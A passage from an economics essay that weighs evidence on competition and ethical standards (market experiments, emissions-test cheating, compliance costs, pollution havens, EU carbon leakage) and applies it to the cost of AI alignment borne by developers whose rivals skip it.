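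This favors Dewatripont and Tirole, whose conditions the experiment roughly meets. Shleifer's argument implies that sellers with lower incomes should have offered fewer harmless products. His assumption about income may still have held for buyers. Lower prices left them with more to spend, which Bartling and Weber suggest is one reason the share didn't fall. But no seller could go bankrupt, because those who sold nothing kept the 100 points they started each round with. The experiment therefore couldn't test what happens to ethical firms near break-even.

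The finding has held up reasonably well. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one later experiment that also found substantial social responsibility in these markets. The published version of the original study, by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), added markets in China, where harmful production was significantly more common. So the level of responsibility varies between places, even if competition doesn't change it much.

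Other experiments have found that markets erode morality. In one by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, participants were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Bartling and Weber point out that every trade in that market killed a mouse. Unlike the buyers in Zurich, participants couldn't pay more for a harmless alternative.

Because results seem to depend so much on the design of the experiment, Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to test the same question independently for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). Each team designed an online experiment with a competitive and a noncompetitive version. The organizers randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of these designs, about 400 per design. They published their analysis plan before collecting the data so that nobody could select convenient results afterward.

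On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral. The effect was about 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147) using each team's own method of analysis. With an effect of this size, if half of the people in the noncompetitive version behaved better than some benchmark, about 47 percent would do so in the competitive version.

Results varied between designs more than chance would explain. In the teams' own analyses, eight of the 45 designs showed at least suggestive evidence that competition harms moral behavior, two showed that it helps, and 35 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten.

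The average result slightly favors Shleifer's view, while the variation fits Dewatripont and Tirole's view that the effect of competition depends on the circumstances. The designs don't test either theory closely, because twenty-three of them measured cheating or deception and another eighteen measured donations or generosity, which are quite different from an owner's decision about how to run a factory.

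### Vehicle inspections

Evidence from vehicle emissions tests comes closer to a firm owner's real decision, and it shows competition doing harm. In New York, private garages test cars for the state at a fixed price of about \$27 in and around New York City and \$11 elsewhere. Garages can't offer discounts, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a lost customer could take thousands of dollars of repair work elsewhere.

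Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so this amounts to passing one more car in every 100 that should fail. Because garages might cluster where people maintain their cars better, Bennett and colleagues controlled for neighborhood, mileage, age and model, and the effect persisted. Nearby rivals had no such effect on garages that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars.

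The details suggest that garages were cheating. Mechanics can more easily manipulate the test on cars from before the 2001 model year, and competition had a noticeable effect only on those cars. It had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones.

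The effect in New York is small, possibly because most garages there already had competitors. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where about half the local inspection markets have only one firm. The government decides how many firms may operate in each market and sets their prices through public tenders. Barahona and colleagues compared how the same firms treated the same cars before and after a rival arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

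A new rival raised a car's chance of passing the whole inspection by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose by about 5 points from 90 percent, so stations rejected only about half as many polluting cars. Measured air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 percent. The effect was strongest where the newcomer ended a monopoly, and further rivals added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they found almost no effect even though cheating there was common. A study of only crowded markets can therefore miss most of the damage from competition.

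Both countries' results match Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction for fixed prices and customers who benefit from misconduct. They also fit Shleifer's general claim that competition spreads misconduct, but not his mechanism, because rivals' cheating couldn't lower the price. Inspections are a harsher test than leather or shoes because drivers want the misconduct, while most shoe buyers don't care how the tannery treats its water. Leike's image generators resemble the inspection stations in that some users wanted the content OpenAI's safeguards blocked.

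The Chilean inspection stations also had good reason to cooperate by staying honest. Two rivals in the same town share a fixed pool of drivers, so if both pass cars that should fail, neither gains customers and both risk losing their concessions. Yet the incumbents' pass rates began to rise at least six months before their new competitors opened, apparently because they wanted a reputation for leniency by the time drivers had a choice.

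## How large compliance costs are compared with costs and profits

How much a standard costs affects both whether a firm can survive while following it and how tempted the owner is to relax it. The hypothetical firm with an 8 percent margin paid 2 percent of its revenue, a figure chosen for convenience. Estimates of real compliance costs range from less than 0.1 percent of revenue to about 5 percent, and are much higher in one industry. The estimates differ partly because economists have measured different things.

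### Spending, lost output and a rival's advantage

Suppose the tannery that treats its waste water sells hides at \$100 and reports spending \$2 a hide on chemicals and a technician. The treatment tanks also take up a yard where workers used to dry hides, so the same workforce finishes fewer hides, which costs another \$1 a hide. The tannery's accounts may not show this loss, but a measure of productivity (output for a given amount of labor, materials and equipment) captures the full \$3. It includes the reported spending because, for example, the technician's work counts as labor but produces no leather.

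If one tannery treats its waste and the tannery next door dumps it, the second saves \$3 a hide. If the law forces the second to treat its waste too, it saves nothing, though both tanneries still report spending \$2 a hide. If it breaks the law and runs a one-in-ten risk of a fine worth \$10 a hide, the expected fine is \$1 and its advantage is \$2. This advantage is the unilateral cost, which is the relevant measure for an aligned developer whose rivals skip alignment. Most surveys measure reported spending instead.

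### What firms spend

The U.S. Census Bureau surveyed about 20,000 manufacturing plants on what they spent to control pollution in 2005. Operating costs for pollution control, including wages, energy and depreciation, came to \$20.7 billion on sales of \$4,735 billion, or 0.44 percent of revenue. Plants also bought \$5.9 billion of pollution-control equipment. Counting those purchases in place of depreciation brings the total to 0.5 percent of revenue.

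Some industries paid much more than others to comply. Operating costs were about 1.1 percent of revenue for paper and basic metals, 0.9 percent for chemicals and 0.1 percent for machinery. Makers of leather and leather goods paid 0.85 percent, two-thirds of it to deal with water. World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)* divides industries more finely and puts the average for the ten most burdened at roughly 3 percent. Those ten spent about three times as much on energy as on compliance.

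Pollution control took a larger share of investment than of revenue. It accounted for 4.6 percent of capital spending across all manufacturers and 16 percent among makers of petroleum and coal products. A firm that has to spend a sixth of its investment budget on pollution control may grow more slowly than a rival that doesn't, even if its running costs are barely higher.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the staff time spent on compliance across the whole economy. They used a government database that describes occupations through 19,636 tasks, and picked out 829 that involve complying with regulation to estimate the share of each occupation's time that goes to compliance. Even for compliance officers, the share is only 34 percent. Combining these shares with wage data for 2002 to 2014, they found that the average firm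 spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance. A broader definition that includes tax compliance gave 3.33 percent.

Firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share on compliance, 47 percent higher than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent higher than the largest firms'. Trebbi and his colleagues attribute this to exemptions for small firms and to the specialists that large firms can afford to hire. Two competitors under the same law can therefore have different costs, and the smaller one may have the advantage.

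Differences within industries are also large. Industry explains only 36 percent of the variation between workplaces, and state and year explain almost none of the rest. The median firm spends less than 1 percent of its wage bill on compliance, but a few spend more than 10 percent. The method can't establish whether these differences reflect scrupulous firms competing with careless ones, because it assigns everyone in an occupation the same share of compliance work. Two firms with the same mix of staff therefore get the same score even if one of them ignores the rules.

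### Costs that firms don't report

Economists estimate the costs missing from company accounts by comparing firms that a rule covers with similar firms that it doesn't. The American Clean Air Act is well suited to this comparison. Under amendments passed in the 1970s, a county that exceeded the federal limit for a pollutant was in "nonattainment", and plants there that emitted the pollutant faced stricter rules than their rivals in counties that met the limit.

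*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) uses nearly 1.2 million annual observations of plants from 1972 to 1993. It compares polluting plants' productivity in years when their county was designated as failing federal air quality standards, which brought stricter rules, with years when it wasn't. Cleaner industries are used to account for other local changes. The stricter rules reduced productivity by 2.6 percent among plants that stayed open.

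They thought the 2.6 percent loss in productivity was too low, partly because they had to measure output by its sales value. If a plant makes less but charges more, sales data understate the loss. In ready-mixed concrete, where they could also count cubic yards, sales-based productivity fell by only 0.6 percent, but prices rose by 2.7 percent, so the physical loss was about 3.3 percent (an imprecise estimate). Across manufacturing, they found that an industry's prices rise by about 0.35 percent for each 1 percent fall in its productivity. Correcting for these price increases raised the estimated loss to 4.0 percent, and also correcting for plants that had closed raised it to 4.8 percent.

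The price correction may be too large because it comes from industry-wide changes in productivity, and firms recover less of a cost when their rivals escape it, as Staples's smaller recovery of such costs shows. For goods sold nationally, the loss could be closer to 3.3 percent, the estimate that corrects only for closures.

The burden also varied widely across industries. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17 percent of their productivity, worth \$9.2 billion a year, while the uncorrected loss for all polluting industries was \$11 billion. Paper mills became 2.5 percent more productive. Carbon monoxide rules were associated with higher productivity at oil refineries, which somewhat supports Porter's view that regulation can pay for itself.

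Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, followed plants under the same law for twenty years. Employment at regulated plants fell by 26 percent and sales by 30 percent relative to plants in unregulated counties, partly because some plants closed and partly because companies expanded elsewhere in the country. Curtis and colleagues built a model in which a productivity loss of 3.5 percent is enough to produce the fall in employment. They chose that number to fit the fall, so it isn't an independent measurement, but it is close to what Greenstone and colleagues found by other means.

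Regulated plants with a cost disadvantage of 3 or 4 percent thus lost nearly a third of their sales relative to unregulated plants. This counts against strategy-stealing, which requires aligned AI to hold its share. The losses built up slowly, in part because the rules made it hard for regulated plants to expand, so a study covering only the first few years would have missed much of the damage.

Digital regulation seems to cost less, by one recent estimate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones. Demirer and colleagues inferred from such changes that the law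 had made data about 22 percent more expensive to use.

This had little effect on total costs because firms spend far more on computing than on storing data, and more still on labor and other inputs. Production costs rose by 0.62 percent for software firms, 0.16 percent for services and 0.08 percent for manufacturers. These figures exclude multinationals and costs that don't vary with output. Demirer and colleagues also cite companies' own estimates of their compliance costs, which range from \$1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to \$70 million for large ones.

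### From revenue to profit

A firm pays for its standard out of profit unless it can raise its price or save money elsewhere. To see how heavy a cost is, divide it by the margin:

$$\text{cost as a share of profit} = \frac{\text{cost as a share of revenue}}{\text{margin}}.$$

The 2 percent compliance cost took a quarter of the hypothetical firm's profit, but it would take two-thirds of the profit of a firm with a 3 percent margin.

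Most of the estimates need to be converted to shares of revenue before they can be compared. Labor costs are about 16 percent of revenue in American manufacturing, according to the World Resources Institute, so 1.34 percent of the wage bill is about 0.21 percent of revenue and 3.33 percent is about 0.53 percent. These shares would be about three times as large for a firm whose wages were half its revenue. The GDPR estimate is a share of variable costs, which were 75 percent of revenue in the hypothetical firm. A plant that loses 4.8 percent of its productivity gives up 4.8 percent of what it could have sold at the same cost.

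| Cost | Share of revenue | Share of profit at an 8% margin | Share of profit at a 3% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance staff, narrow definition | 0.21% | 3% | 7% |
| Pollution control, average manufacturer | 0.44% | 5% | 15% |
| GDPR, software firms | 0.47% | 6% | 16% |
| Compliance staff, broad definition | 0.53% | 7% | 18% |
| Pollution control, ten most burdened industries | 3% | 38% | 100% |
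| Clean Air Act, polluting plants in nonattainment counties | 4.8% | 60% | 160% |

The last two columns assume that the firm absorbs the whole cost. That assumption is too pessimistic for the pollution-control survey, since a firm's domestic rivals mostly had to follow similar rules and could raise their prices too. It is more realistic for the Clean Air Act row, which compares regulated plants with unregulated ones. The rows can't be added together because they overlap. For instance, an environmental technician's wages may count as both pollution control and compliance staff.

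Greenstone and colleagues put the cost of the air rules at about \$21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits. This is much lower than the 60 percent in the table because they used the profits of the entire manufacturing sector, \$236 billion a year, although the cost fell on polluting plants in nonattainment counties. Those plants produced about \$412 billion of goods. Without the rules they would have produced about \$433 billion and, at an 8 percent margin, earned about \$35 billion. The \$21 billion loss is 60 percent of that profit. If the plants recovered 35 percent of the loss through higher prices, they would still have lost about 40 percent of their profit.

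Regulators face the same problem when they judge whether a rule is affordable. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace safety rules, treats a cost as significant for small businesses if it reaches 1 percent of revenue or 5 percent of profit. A firm whose profit is less than 20 percent of its revenue reaches the profit threshold first. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* reports that, by OSHA's figures for a rule on silica dust, costs to small businesses exceeded the revenue threshold in one industry and the profit threshold in 15.

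### The firms and rules missing from the record

Surveys miss firms that have closed, so they can understate compliance costs. Greenstone and colleagues found that nonattainment raised a polluting plant's chance of closing in a given year by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.7 percent. To correct for the missing plants, they assumed only that closed plants did worse than the median plant. If 6 percent of a group closes, the median for the whole group is then at the 44th percentile of the survivors. This correction added 0.7 percentage points to the estimated loss. Stronger assumptions made the correction about three times as large, so the estimate depends heavily on what is assumed about plants that nobody could observe.

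Firms that never opened are even harder to count. Trebbi and his colleagues measured only existing firms, and they left out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that the GDPR drove some apps off the market and discouraged developers from making new ones, and the 0.62 percent figure leaves out the apps that were never built.

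The evidence also leaves out rules that would ruin an industry, because governments seldom adopt them. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled on the textile industry's challenge to OSHA's limits on cotton dust. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the Court held that Congress had required such standards to be feasible but had not required their benefits to exceed their costs. American courts have considered a standard economically feasible if it doesn't threaten the industry's existence or competitive stability. In a case about grain dust (published by Justia), a court found that OSHA lacked substantial evidence that its standard was economically feasible.

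An agency that expects such challenges has good reason to propose rules that firms can afford. OSHA's proposed rule on heat at work is typical. Agri-Pulse's *Heat proposal should be affordable for farms, OSHA says* reports that the estimated cost exceeded 1 percent of revenue in only five of 298 industries, and OSHA attributed those five to poor data. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, urges OSHA in *Advocacy Files Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Heat Injury and Illness Prevention* (2025) to define feasibility by weighing costs against benefits. That test would change the record of which rules go ahead, because it could block a cheap rule that achieves little and, in principle, allow a ruinous one that saves many lives.

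The Clean Air Act is a partial exception. A polluting plant opening or expanding in a nonattainment county had to achieve the lowest possible emission rate, whatever the cost. In cleaner counties, regulators negotiated with each new plant and took the expense into account. The largest cost in the table comes from a rule that Congress partly exempted from any test of affordability. This is only one law, but it suggests the other costs are low partly because lawmakers and regulators kept them low.

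### Whether the alignment tax is comparable

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that the alignment tax resembles ethical firms' costs in size and kind. The measurements support the claim about size only if the tax is at most a few percent of revenue. Leike feared that a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive. That is twice the largest figure in the table, and it would eliminate the profit of a firm with an 8 percent margin.

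A 10 percent tax on one input could add little to a developer's total costs. The GDPR made data 28 percent more expensive for software firms but raised their production costs by less than 1 percent. However, computing power, which Leike used to measure the tax, is a much bigger expense for an AI developer than data storage is for most software firms, so a tax on it would raise total costs by a larger percentage.

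The main evidence about a larger cost comes from makers of organic chemicals. After losing about 17 percent of their productivity, their plants in nonattainment counties still produced roughly \$45 billion of goods a year. This may be less encouraging than it sounds, because the plants may have been running only until their equipment wore out, and some of the companies may have had patents or specialized customers that let them charge more.

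Selection weakens the premise further. A legislature can drop a safety rule that would bankrupt the industry, but the alignment tax depends on how hard the technical problem turns out to be. Developers' current spending on alignment may also understate the tax, because they are more likely to adopt cheap methods. A method that doubled the cost of a model might be necessary even if developers have not adopted it.

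The costs also differ in whether a firm can get a price in advance. The Clean Air Act often required plants to install specific equipment that already existed, so a manager could ask a supplier for a price, but a developer can't do that for an alignment method that nobody has invented.

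## How much industry moves to countries with weaker environmental rules

Part of the business that American plants lost under the Clean Air Act went to less regulated counties. Moving production to another country is harder, and most industries have lost far less business to countries with weaker environmental rules, though a few have lost a lot.

The pollution haven effect is the loss of trade or production that follows when a country tightens its environmental rules. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade moves dirty industry to the countries with the weakest rules. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because many other things also determine where production is cheapest. Suppose strict rules add \$3 to the cost of a ton of Canadian paper but cheap timber saves \$20. If Canada tightens its rules further, it will lose some sales, but freer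 trade may still bring paper mills to Canada.

The evidence for the pollution haven hypothesis is weak. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study of 43 countries that found international trade reduced sulfur dioxide pollution. One possible reason is that dirty industries need a lot of capital, which is expensive in poor countries. They also cite research by Arik Levinson showing that American imports shifted toward cleaner goods between 1972 and 2001, although the shift might have been larger if American rules had been laxer. The pollution haven effect is more relevant to a firm that bears a cost its rivals don't, because it concerns what that cost does when everything else stays the same.

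### A threshold between home and foreign production

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, model two countries that can each make the same goods. The home country taxes pollution more heavily than the foreign one. Each sector of the economy, such as chemicals, contains many industries, which Levinson and Taylor rank from the cleanest to the dirtiest. The cost of making one unit at home is

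$$c = k\,\tau^{\alpha}\,w^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\tau$ is the tax on pollution, $w$ is the cost of labor and capital, and $\alpha$ is the share of the industry's revenue that goes on pollution taxes. The constant $k$ is the same in both countries. If asterisks mark the foreign values, the home country makes the product when $c < c^*$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{w}{w^*} < \left(\frac{\tau^*}{\tau}\right)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

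The left side compares the cost of labor and capital in the two countries and is the same for every industry in the sector. The right side is 1 for an industry that doesn't pollute and falls as industries get dirtier. The two sides are equal at a threshold industry in the ranking. The home country makes everything cleaner than that and imports everything dirtier.

Suppose labor and capital cost 10 percent less at home, and the home pollution tax is twice the foreign one. Industries that spend more than about 13 percent of their revenue on pollution taxes then move abroad. If the home country raises its tax to three times the foreign level, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, so an industry at 11 percent moves and one at 5 percent stays. But in a sector where labor and capital cost 40 percent less at home, the threshold would be about 32 percent even with the higher tax. A dirty industry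 with a large advantage in labor and capital costs can therefore stay while a cleaner one with a small advantage leaves.

### Why early studies found nothing

Many early studies compared industries at a single point in time to see whether those with high pollution-control costs faced more imports. They often found no connection, and sometimes found that the industries with the highest costs were leading exporters. One popular explanation was that pollution control is too cheap to affect trade. Another was the Porter hypothesis, which holds that regulation can prompt innovations that offset its cost. Levinson and Taylor instead attribute the results to the studies' method of comparing industries at a single point in time.

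The main problem was that industries differ in ways the studies couldn't observe. American trade with Canada and Mexico shows how misleading this can be. Pollution-control costs were 4.8 percent of value added (roughly, sales minus purchased materials) in the 20 sectors where they were highest, and 0.12 percent in the 20 where they were lowest. The United States imported relatively more goods from the high-cost sectors from Canada, where the rules were probably strict, and relatively more from the low-cost sectors from Mexico, where they were probably lax. Levinson and Taylor attribute this to Canada's natural resources, which suit dirty industries, and Mexico's cheap labor, which suits cleaner ones.

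Trade also changes the measured cost of regulation. Suppose a sector consists of two industries of equal size, one spending 1 percent of its value added on pollution control and the other 5 percent, for an average of 3 percent. New rules double both costs. The dirtier industry closes, buyers import its products instead, and the sector's average falls to 2 percent. An economist would see imports rise while the measured cost of regulation fell.

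Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that a government could also obscure the effect of environmental rules by exempting its main exporters. Strict rules would then apply mostly to industries that face little foreign competition, and researchers might wrongly conclude that strictness does no harm.

### American trade with Canada and Mexico

Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 sectors from 1977 to 1986 and tested whether imports grew most where pollution-control costs rose most. Comparing changes removes the effect of any constant advantage, such as Canada's timber. Because trade can itself affect measured costs, they predicted each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it was located in 1977. A state may change its rules because other industries there pollute more or its residents grow richer, and these reasons are unrelated to the sector's own imports.

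A 1 percent rise in pollution-control costs increased net imports by about 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. Without the correction for trade's effect on costs, the estimates were about 0.2 and 0.4 percent. The table gives the resulting change over the whole period, in 1982 dollars.

| | Average sector | 20 sectors whose costs rose most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in pollution-control costs, as a share of value added | 0.64 points | 2.7 points |
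| Extra net imports from Mexico due to regulation | \$14 million | \$82 million |
| Total growth in trade with Mexico | \$154 million | \$143 million |
| Extra net imports from Canada due to regulation | \$79 million | \$453 million |
| Total growth in trade with Canada | \$601 million | \$595 million |

Regulation thus accounts for about 10 percent of the growth in trade for the average sector. For the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, the figures imply that it accounts for more than half of the growth in trade with Mexico and three-quarters with Canada. Levinson and Taylor warn, however, that an average estimate may not apply to extreme cases.

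The average sector shipped \$15.6 billion of goods a year, so the extra imports from the two countries together equaled 0.6 percent of its output. In the 20 hardest-hit sectors, they equaled about 2.5 percent. A firm in the average sector would have come close to keeping its market share, as strategy-stealing requires, at least against rivals in these two countries.

The estimates are imprecise. The variables that Levinson and Taylor used to predict costs failed one standard test of validity, although dropping or changing them never eliminated the effect. According to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, Levinson later argued that the result shows imports rising where the gap between countries' rules is widening, not that high costs as such cause high imports.

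### Battery recycling

The clearest case of displacement is in car battery recycling. Almost all the lead in old car batteries goes into new ones, and recovering it can release lead into the air. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for airborne lead from 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied the effects in both countries.

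The rule reduced airborne lead in the United States. Lead levels near plants that had exceeded the new limit, most of them battery recyclers, fell by 44 percent relative to areas already below it, partly because fewer batteries were reaching American recyclers. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, began to climb within months of the rule change, and were four times as high by the end of 2014.

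Mexico's recyclers grew accordingly. Their value added rose by 62 percent between 2003 and 2008, slightly less than in similar metal industries. Over the next five years it rose by 243 percent, while the similar industries shrank by 2 percent. The data cover only 11 plants in 2008 and 15 in 2013, and Mexico's economic census is held only every five years, so Tanaka and colleagues couldn't follow production year by year.

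They could follow births more closely, comparing mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with mothers two to four miles away and controlling for the hospital and year of birth. After the American rule took effect, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5 percent. The increase was confined to hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families. In those hospitals, the share rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 12.8 percent, and average birthweight fell by 38.5 grams.

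These effects are large compared with those in most studies of pollution and birthweight. Tanaka and colleagues think their size is plausible, because lead is especially toxic and the mothers were especially vulnerable. Nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City at the time, so the evidence linking the plants to the births is indirect. But the effects appeared in 2009, just after the American rule, with no sign of them beforehand.

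The American industry shrank less than the fourfold rise in exports might suggest. Its output of recycled lead fell by 13 percent between 2007 and 2014. Five of the 15 plants operating in 2007 had stopped by 2014, but a large new one had opened in South Carolina. Most of the recycling therefore stayed in the United States, under a limit ten times as strict as Mexico's.

### Evidence from other industries

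The battery study matters partly because few others have found dirty production moving from a rich country to a poorer one. Studies of moves within the United States find larger effects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study of New York State, which found that strict federal air rules reduced the number of plants relocating to a county by nearly 63 percent. Counties in the same state offer similar wages, roads and customers, so the rules can decide where a plant goes. Wages, roads and customers differ much more between countries, so environmental rules are less likely to decide the location.

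Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that imports of dirty goods increase when a country tightens its environmental rules, but the effect is small and mostly limited to a few sectors. Their own study of energy prices, which carbon taxes raise, covered 42 countries from 1996 to 2011. When the energy price gap between two countries widened by 10 percent, imports from the country with cheaper energy rose by 0.2 percent. Differences in energy prices explained only 0.01 percent of the variation in trade.

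The evidence on foreign investment is less consistent. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe a study in which American multinationals increased their foreign output by 9 percent after coming under stricter air rules at home. But Tanaka and colleagues note that the additional investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries. Other studies found no effect on investment.

OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* covers 3,364 listed manufacturers from 24 countries, all with existing foreign assets. It estimates that a carbon tax of \$55 a tonne in developed countries alone would raise the foreign share of these firms' assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27 percent. Firms increased their foreign assets when energy at home became relatively more expensive, but the study found no clear decrease when it became cheaper. If firms don't move back, a temporary cost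 could have a lasting effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that firms respond differently to rising and falling prices.

One of the more recent estimates is larger. In *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, Karlsson (2025) examined trade among 31 countries from 1990 to 2006, using an index of how strict each country's environmental policy was. Karlsson tested whether differences in strictness explained trade between two countries beyond what their size and the cost of trading would predict. These differences had no detectable effect on manufacturing exports as a whole. In the five most polluting sectors, a 10 percent increase in the exporter's strictness relative to the importer's reduced exports by 1.1 percent.

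Karlsson then estimated the effect separately for nine sectors. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Sector | Change in exports when relative strictness rises 10% | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other chemicals | −1.6% | −2.8 to −0.4 |
| Industrial chemicals | −1.5% | −2.5 to −0.5 |
| Nonferrous metals | −1.3% | −2.7 to +0.1 |
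| Iron and steel | −1.2% | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Nonmetallic minerals | −1.0% | −2.2 to +0.2 |
| Metal products | −1.0% | −2.0 to 0.0 |
| Pulp and paper | −0.8% | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Rubber products | −0.3% | −1.7 to +1.1 |
| Leather products | +0.5% | −1.5 to +2.5 |

After allowing for chance results among nine tests, Karlsson accepts an effect only for iron and steel and the two groups of chemicals. Earlier researchers had called these industries "footloose" because they depend little on local resources and can relocate fairly easily. This fits the theory, but the table supports it less firmly than a count of significant results suggests, because the estimate for nonferrous metals is as large as the one for iron and steel, though less certain.

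The overall estimate also depends on how Karlsson sets up the analysis. The effect of strictness was no longer statistically significant when Karlsson included domestic sales without controlling for globalization. The model also removes everything that affects a country's exports in a given sector and year, including much of the influence of its environmental rules, so the estimate relies on the limited variation that remains. The estimate is still consistent with several other recent studies that used different methods. Karlsson suggests that the effect itself may have grown since the early research, because low trade barriers make it easier to import from countries with weak rules.

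### Carbon leakage from Europe

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, lets researchers study a large unilateral cost as it changes. Power plants and factories must hand in one tradable allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Economists use the term "carbon leakage" for the movement of production and its emissions to countries without a carbon price because of this cost.

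In the early years of the EU's carbon market, there was little sign that industry was moving abroad. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares French manufacturers covered by the market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 percent in 2005–2007 and 16 percent in 2008–2012, apparently by investing in cleaner equipment, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. Their imports rose by an estimated 4.5 percent in the second period, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 10 percent to a rise of nearly 19 percent.

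Manufacturers received most of their allowances free during these years, so this result does not prove that firms can pay for a standard their rivals escape. Suppose a steelworks emits 100 tonnes and gets 90 free allowances when the price is €20. It spends €200 on the other ten instead of €2,000 on all 100. Free allowances therefore remove most of the cost disadvantage but keep the full incentive to cut emissions, because each tonne the steelworks avoids still saves or earns it €20. Allowances were also cheap, costing almost nothing by the end of 2007 and between €8 and €15 for much of the following period.

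Colmer and colleagues left free allowances out of their main analysis, partly because they had no credible way to test the effect of those allowances. Their results show that these firms could cut emissions cheaply, but are weaker evidence about how the firms would have fared if they had had to pay for all their allowances.

Leakage showed up later among the customers of regulated industries, rather than among the regulated firms themselves. A French carmaker doesn't need an allowance to use steel, but it can avoid the carbon cost in the price of European steel by buying from Turkey. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) compared French manufacturers' imports of products covered by the EU's emissions trading system, such as steel, cement and glass, with their imports of products it doesn't cover. By 2019, the system had raised the share of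 covered imports that came from outside the EU by 4.3 percentage points, from 29.7 to 34 percent.

The change was statistically significant only from 2013 onward, which helps explain why studies of earlier years missed it. It also happened while free allowances were still widespread. But the figures cover only how firms divided their imports among foreign suppliers. They leave out what firms bought in France, so European producers' share of all sales probably fell by less.

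The EU began removing some of the protection in January 2026, when it started phasing out free allowances, according to Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. A charge on the carbon content of certain imports will replace them, but Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, warns that European producers will still be at a disadvantage when they export to countries with a low carbon price or none. Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) finds that recent changes in carbon pricing have hurt regulated firms' finances by a measurable but manageable amount. How European exporters fare over the next few years should be better evidence about unilateral costs than anything from the system's first decade.

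### Which industries moved

Whether an industry moves depends on more than how much it pollutes. Tanaka and colleagues cite research by Ederington, Levinson and Minier which found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs tend to be the least mobile. Many have expensive plants that can't be moved, or depend on nearby raw materials, suppliers or customers. Cement, for example, is costly to ship relative to its price, and early studies of Europe's carbon market found little sign that imports replaced European cement. An average across all industries is therefore a poor guide to how the few that are both mobile and heavily regulated behave.

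Battery recycling is one of those few. A truck can carry used batteries across the border, and the recovered lead is worth shipping back. Lead is the same wherever it comes from, so an American recycler can't charge more for producing it cleanly. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants a total of \$9.6 million a year. That is about \$9 per tonne of lead the industry produced in 2007, a small fraction of the metal's price. The estimate may have missed some costs, and older plants probably faced much higher ones. But in a market this close to perfect competition, even a small cost can make a firm lose business.

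Business can also move while the factories stay put. Mainly batteries, rather than factories, crossed the Mexican border, and French manufacturers shifted their steel orders without any steelworks relocating. A count of factories that moved abroad would miss both changes. AI developers may lose business in the same way, since a customer can switch to a foreign model without anyone moving a data center.

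Most regulated industries kept nearly all their business, but many had some protection from foreign rivals, such as heavy products that are expensive to ship, reliance on local resources, or free emissions allowances. Most of the pollution record therefore gives weaker support to the hopeful argument's premise about real competition. Industries with less protection are a better test, and their results are mixed. American battery recyclers lost about an eighth of their output in seven years, and most of them survived. The loss might have been greater over a longer period or with a larger gap between American and foreign rules.

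## Whether governments lower their standards to attract industry

A national rule imposes the same cost on rival firms only within one country. The country may still lose business to countries without the rule, and its government may relax the rule to win the business back. A government could drop a law that makes all AI developers in its country bear an alignment tax for the same reason.

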